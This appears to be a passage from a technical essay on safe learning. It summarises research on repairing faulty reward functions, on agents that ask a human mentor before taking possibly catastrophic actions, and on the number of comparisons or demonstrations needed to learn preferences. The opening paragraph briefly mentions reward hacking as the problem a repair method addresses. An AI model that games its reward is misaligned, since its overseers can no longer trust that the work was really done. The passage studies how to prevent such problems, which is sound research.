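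*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a newer, more encouraging test. It describes PBRR, a method for correcting a faulty reward, and trains new policies on the corrected rewards from different random starting points. The rewards mostly remained usable. Training for longer than during the repair improved the results in a simulated pandemic, but much longer training made the policy worse in a simulated task of monitoring blood glucose. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, which makes PBRR less useful to someone with a stronger training method or a larger budget.

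### Low regret and one ruinous error

So far the system could recover from its mistakes. Suppose instead that a learner loses 1,000 in one round and nothing in the next 999,999. Its average regret is only 0.001, but if the single loss is a fatal crash, the low average does little to make up for it.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the loss in each round as the probability of a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each round. If the probabilities of catastrophe add up to log T over T rounds, which would be excellent regret in a dueling bandit, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is at most exp(−log T), or 1/T. For a million rounds, the average risk per round is only 0.000014, but the chance of avoiding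 catastrophe throughout is no better than one in a million.

The usual goal of making average regret approach zero is therefore too weak. Plaut and colleagues require the total excess risk over the whole run to approach zero as the run gets longer.

Some definitions of regret don't count the lasting loss from an irreversible mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Once the agent is in Hell, its actions make no difference, so its regret relative to the best actions available there stops growing. But over T rounds it earns T − 1 less reward than an agent that went to Heaven, which is 999,999 over a million rounds.

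The example also shows why experiment alone can't solve the problem. An agent that tries an unknown action may end up in Hell, but if it never tries the action, it may miss Heaven.

### Asking for help before acting

In both papers, the agent can ask a human mentor what they would do in the current situation. If there are only two possible actions, the answer amounts to a comparison without noise. The agent aims to do almost as well as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

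The 2024 paper proves that this is impossible in general. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks questions shrinks to zero, then in the worst case its chance of catastrophe approaches 100 per cent, even when the mentor would certainly avoid it. This remains true even if the agent knows every future situation in advance.

To illustrate the proof, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a small risk that is greatest in the middle of the section and averages 0.000025. An agent with a million rounds and 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving all these risks is roughly 1 in 77,000.

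There have to be more sections than questions, or the agent could ask about every section. There also have to be fewer sections than rounds, because with as many sections as rounds, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would have a fair chance of surviving.

The positive result requires three main conditions:

- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. An example is the class of rules that intervene when a risk score passes some threshold, provided the scores aren't too concentrated.
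- An action that the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation.
- The agent can measure how far the current situation is from earlier ones.

Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the excess risk and the share of rounds with questions approach zero. In each round, it works as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor what to do and give less weight to the policies that would have acted differently.
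2. Draw a policy according to the current weights and see what action it proposes.
3. If the mentor has never taken that action in a similar enough situation, ask before acting. Otherwise, take the action.

The questions in step 1 limit how many times the agent takes a wrong action. Step 3 limits the damage from each one, because the agent acts alone only if the mentor has done the same thing in a similar situation.

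In step 3, the agent asks a question whenever the situation is unfamiliar, so unlike a rule based on the value of information, this step doesn't rely on the agent's beliefs about what could go wrong. But the agent also asks about many situations that are new but harmless.

The agent doesn't identify the objective either. It never finds out how dangerous the rejected action was, and the algorithm doesn't use that information. The same guarantee holds for every pattern of risks that meets the second condition. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor's judgment leads to disaster.

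### How many questions this takes

The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 result gives these figures:

| Features | Share of rounds with a question | Excess risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

With ten features, both figures would take 10⁴² rounds to fall to their one-feature levels. The agent has to collect examples near every kind of situation that arises, and the number of kinds grows exponentially with the number of features.

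The 2025 paper extends the method to tasks in which actions change later situations, some changes are permanent, and nobody resets the agent. Any algorithm that keeps the total excess risk low enough in the earlier problem also does nearly as well as the mentor in these tasks, because an agent with a small risk of straying from the mentor's path over the whole run is unlikely to end up anywhere much worse than the mentor would. Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which the paper describes as only barely slower than T when n is large. The paper assumes that the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is still a major open problem, and says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

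For cases where no mentor is available, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. An agent that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret, because a single loss has no upper limit. Cautious exploration can keep regret growing more slowly than T if situations arise independently from a fixed distribution. No such guarantee is possible if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no safe way to find out where acting would help. The results assume that doing nothing is safe, which may not be true of a car in moving traffic.

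### Is learning everything in advance affordable?

Someone who favours minimising regret can object that identification is still impractical, because nobody can learn every preference in case an option disappears, a task changes or an unfamiliar danger arises. The strength of this objection depends on which of these changes the developer is preparing for.

Preparing for a withdrawal doesn't require estimating the whole preference matrix. In the earlier example, 100 options follow the Bradley–Terry model, and each beats the next one down with probability 0.6. The sum of inverse squared gaps, which determines the number of comparisons, is 537 for finding the best option. Finding the best of the remaining 99 adds about 533, so preparing to lose the winner roughly doubles the number of comparisons. A full ranking, which covers any combination of withdrawals, has a sum of 10,000. That is about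 19 times the sum for finding the winner, but a full ranking still takes far fewer comparisons than estimating the whole matrix.

Near-ties increase the number of comparisons needed for a ranking, but the developer can leave many of them unresolved. With a gap of 0.01, ordering two options with a 1 per cent chance of error takes about 23,000 comparisons, and choosing the wrong one loses only 0.01 per use.

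The number of demonstrations needed for new tasks depends on how much structure the reward has and on who chooses the tasks. Amin and colleagues show that an agent that can design its own tasks needs about log(1/ε) demonstrations to identify the reward of every state to within ε. In each task, the person can stay in a state or move to a reference state with a reward of zero, and the agent adds a known bonus or penalty to each state. The person stays if the state's reward plus this adjustment is above zero. Each demonstration gives the person's choice in every state, so it halves the range of possible values for every unknown reward. Seven demonstrations are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.01.

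Those seven demonstrations could take a lot of work, because a full policy for 1,000 states contains 1,000 decisions and real people make mistakes. Ordinary comparisons can still be practical if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. By the earlier estimate of 400 comparisons for a standard error of 0.1, ten features would take about 4,000, provided the developer can construct pairs that are evenly matched apart from the feature being measured. The system would then be ready for any task that depends only on those ten features.

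The objection is strongest for irreversible mistakes. If ten features can each take ten values that matter, there are 10 billion combinations, and no annotation budget covers them. Asking on demand needs fewer labels because the agent asks only about situations that arise, but a mentor must be able to answer before the agent acts. The 2025 paper suggests that an initial set of data would remove the need to cover every kind of situation with live questions and could greatly improve the paper's bounds. A developer could collect demonstrations for the common combinations before deployment and keep a person available for the rest.
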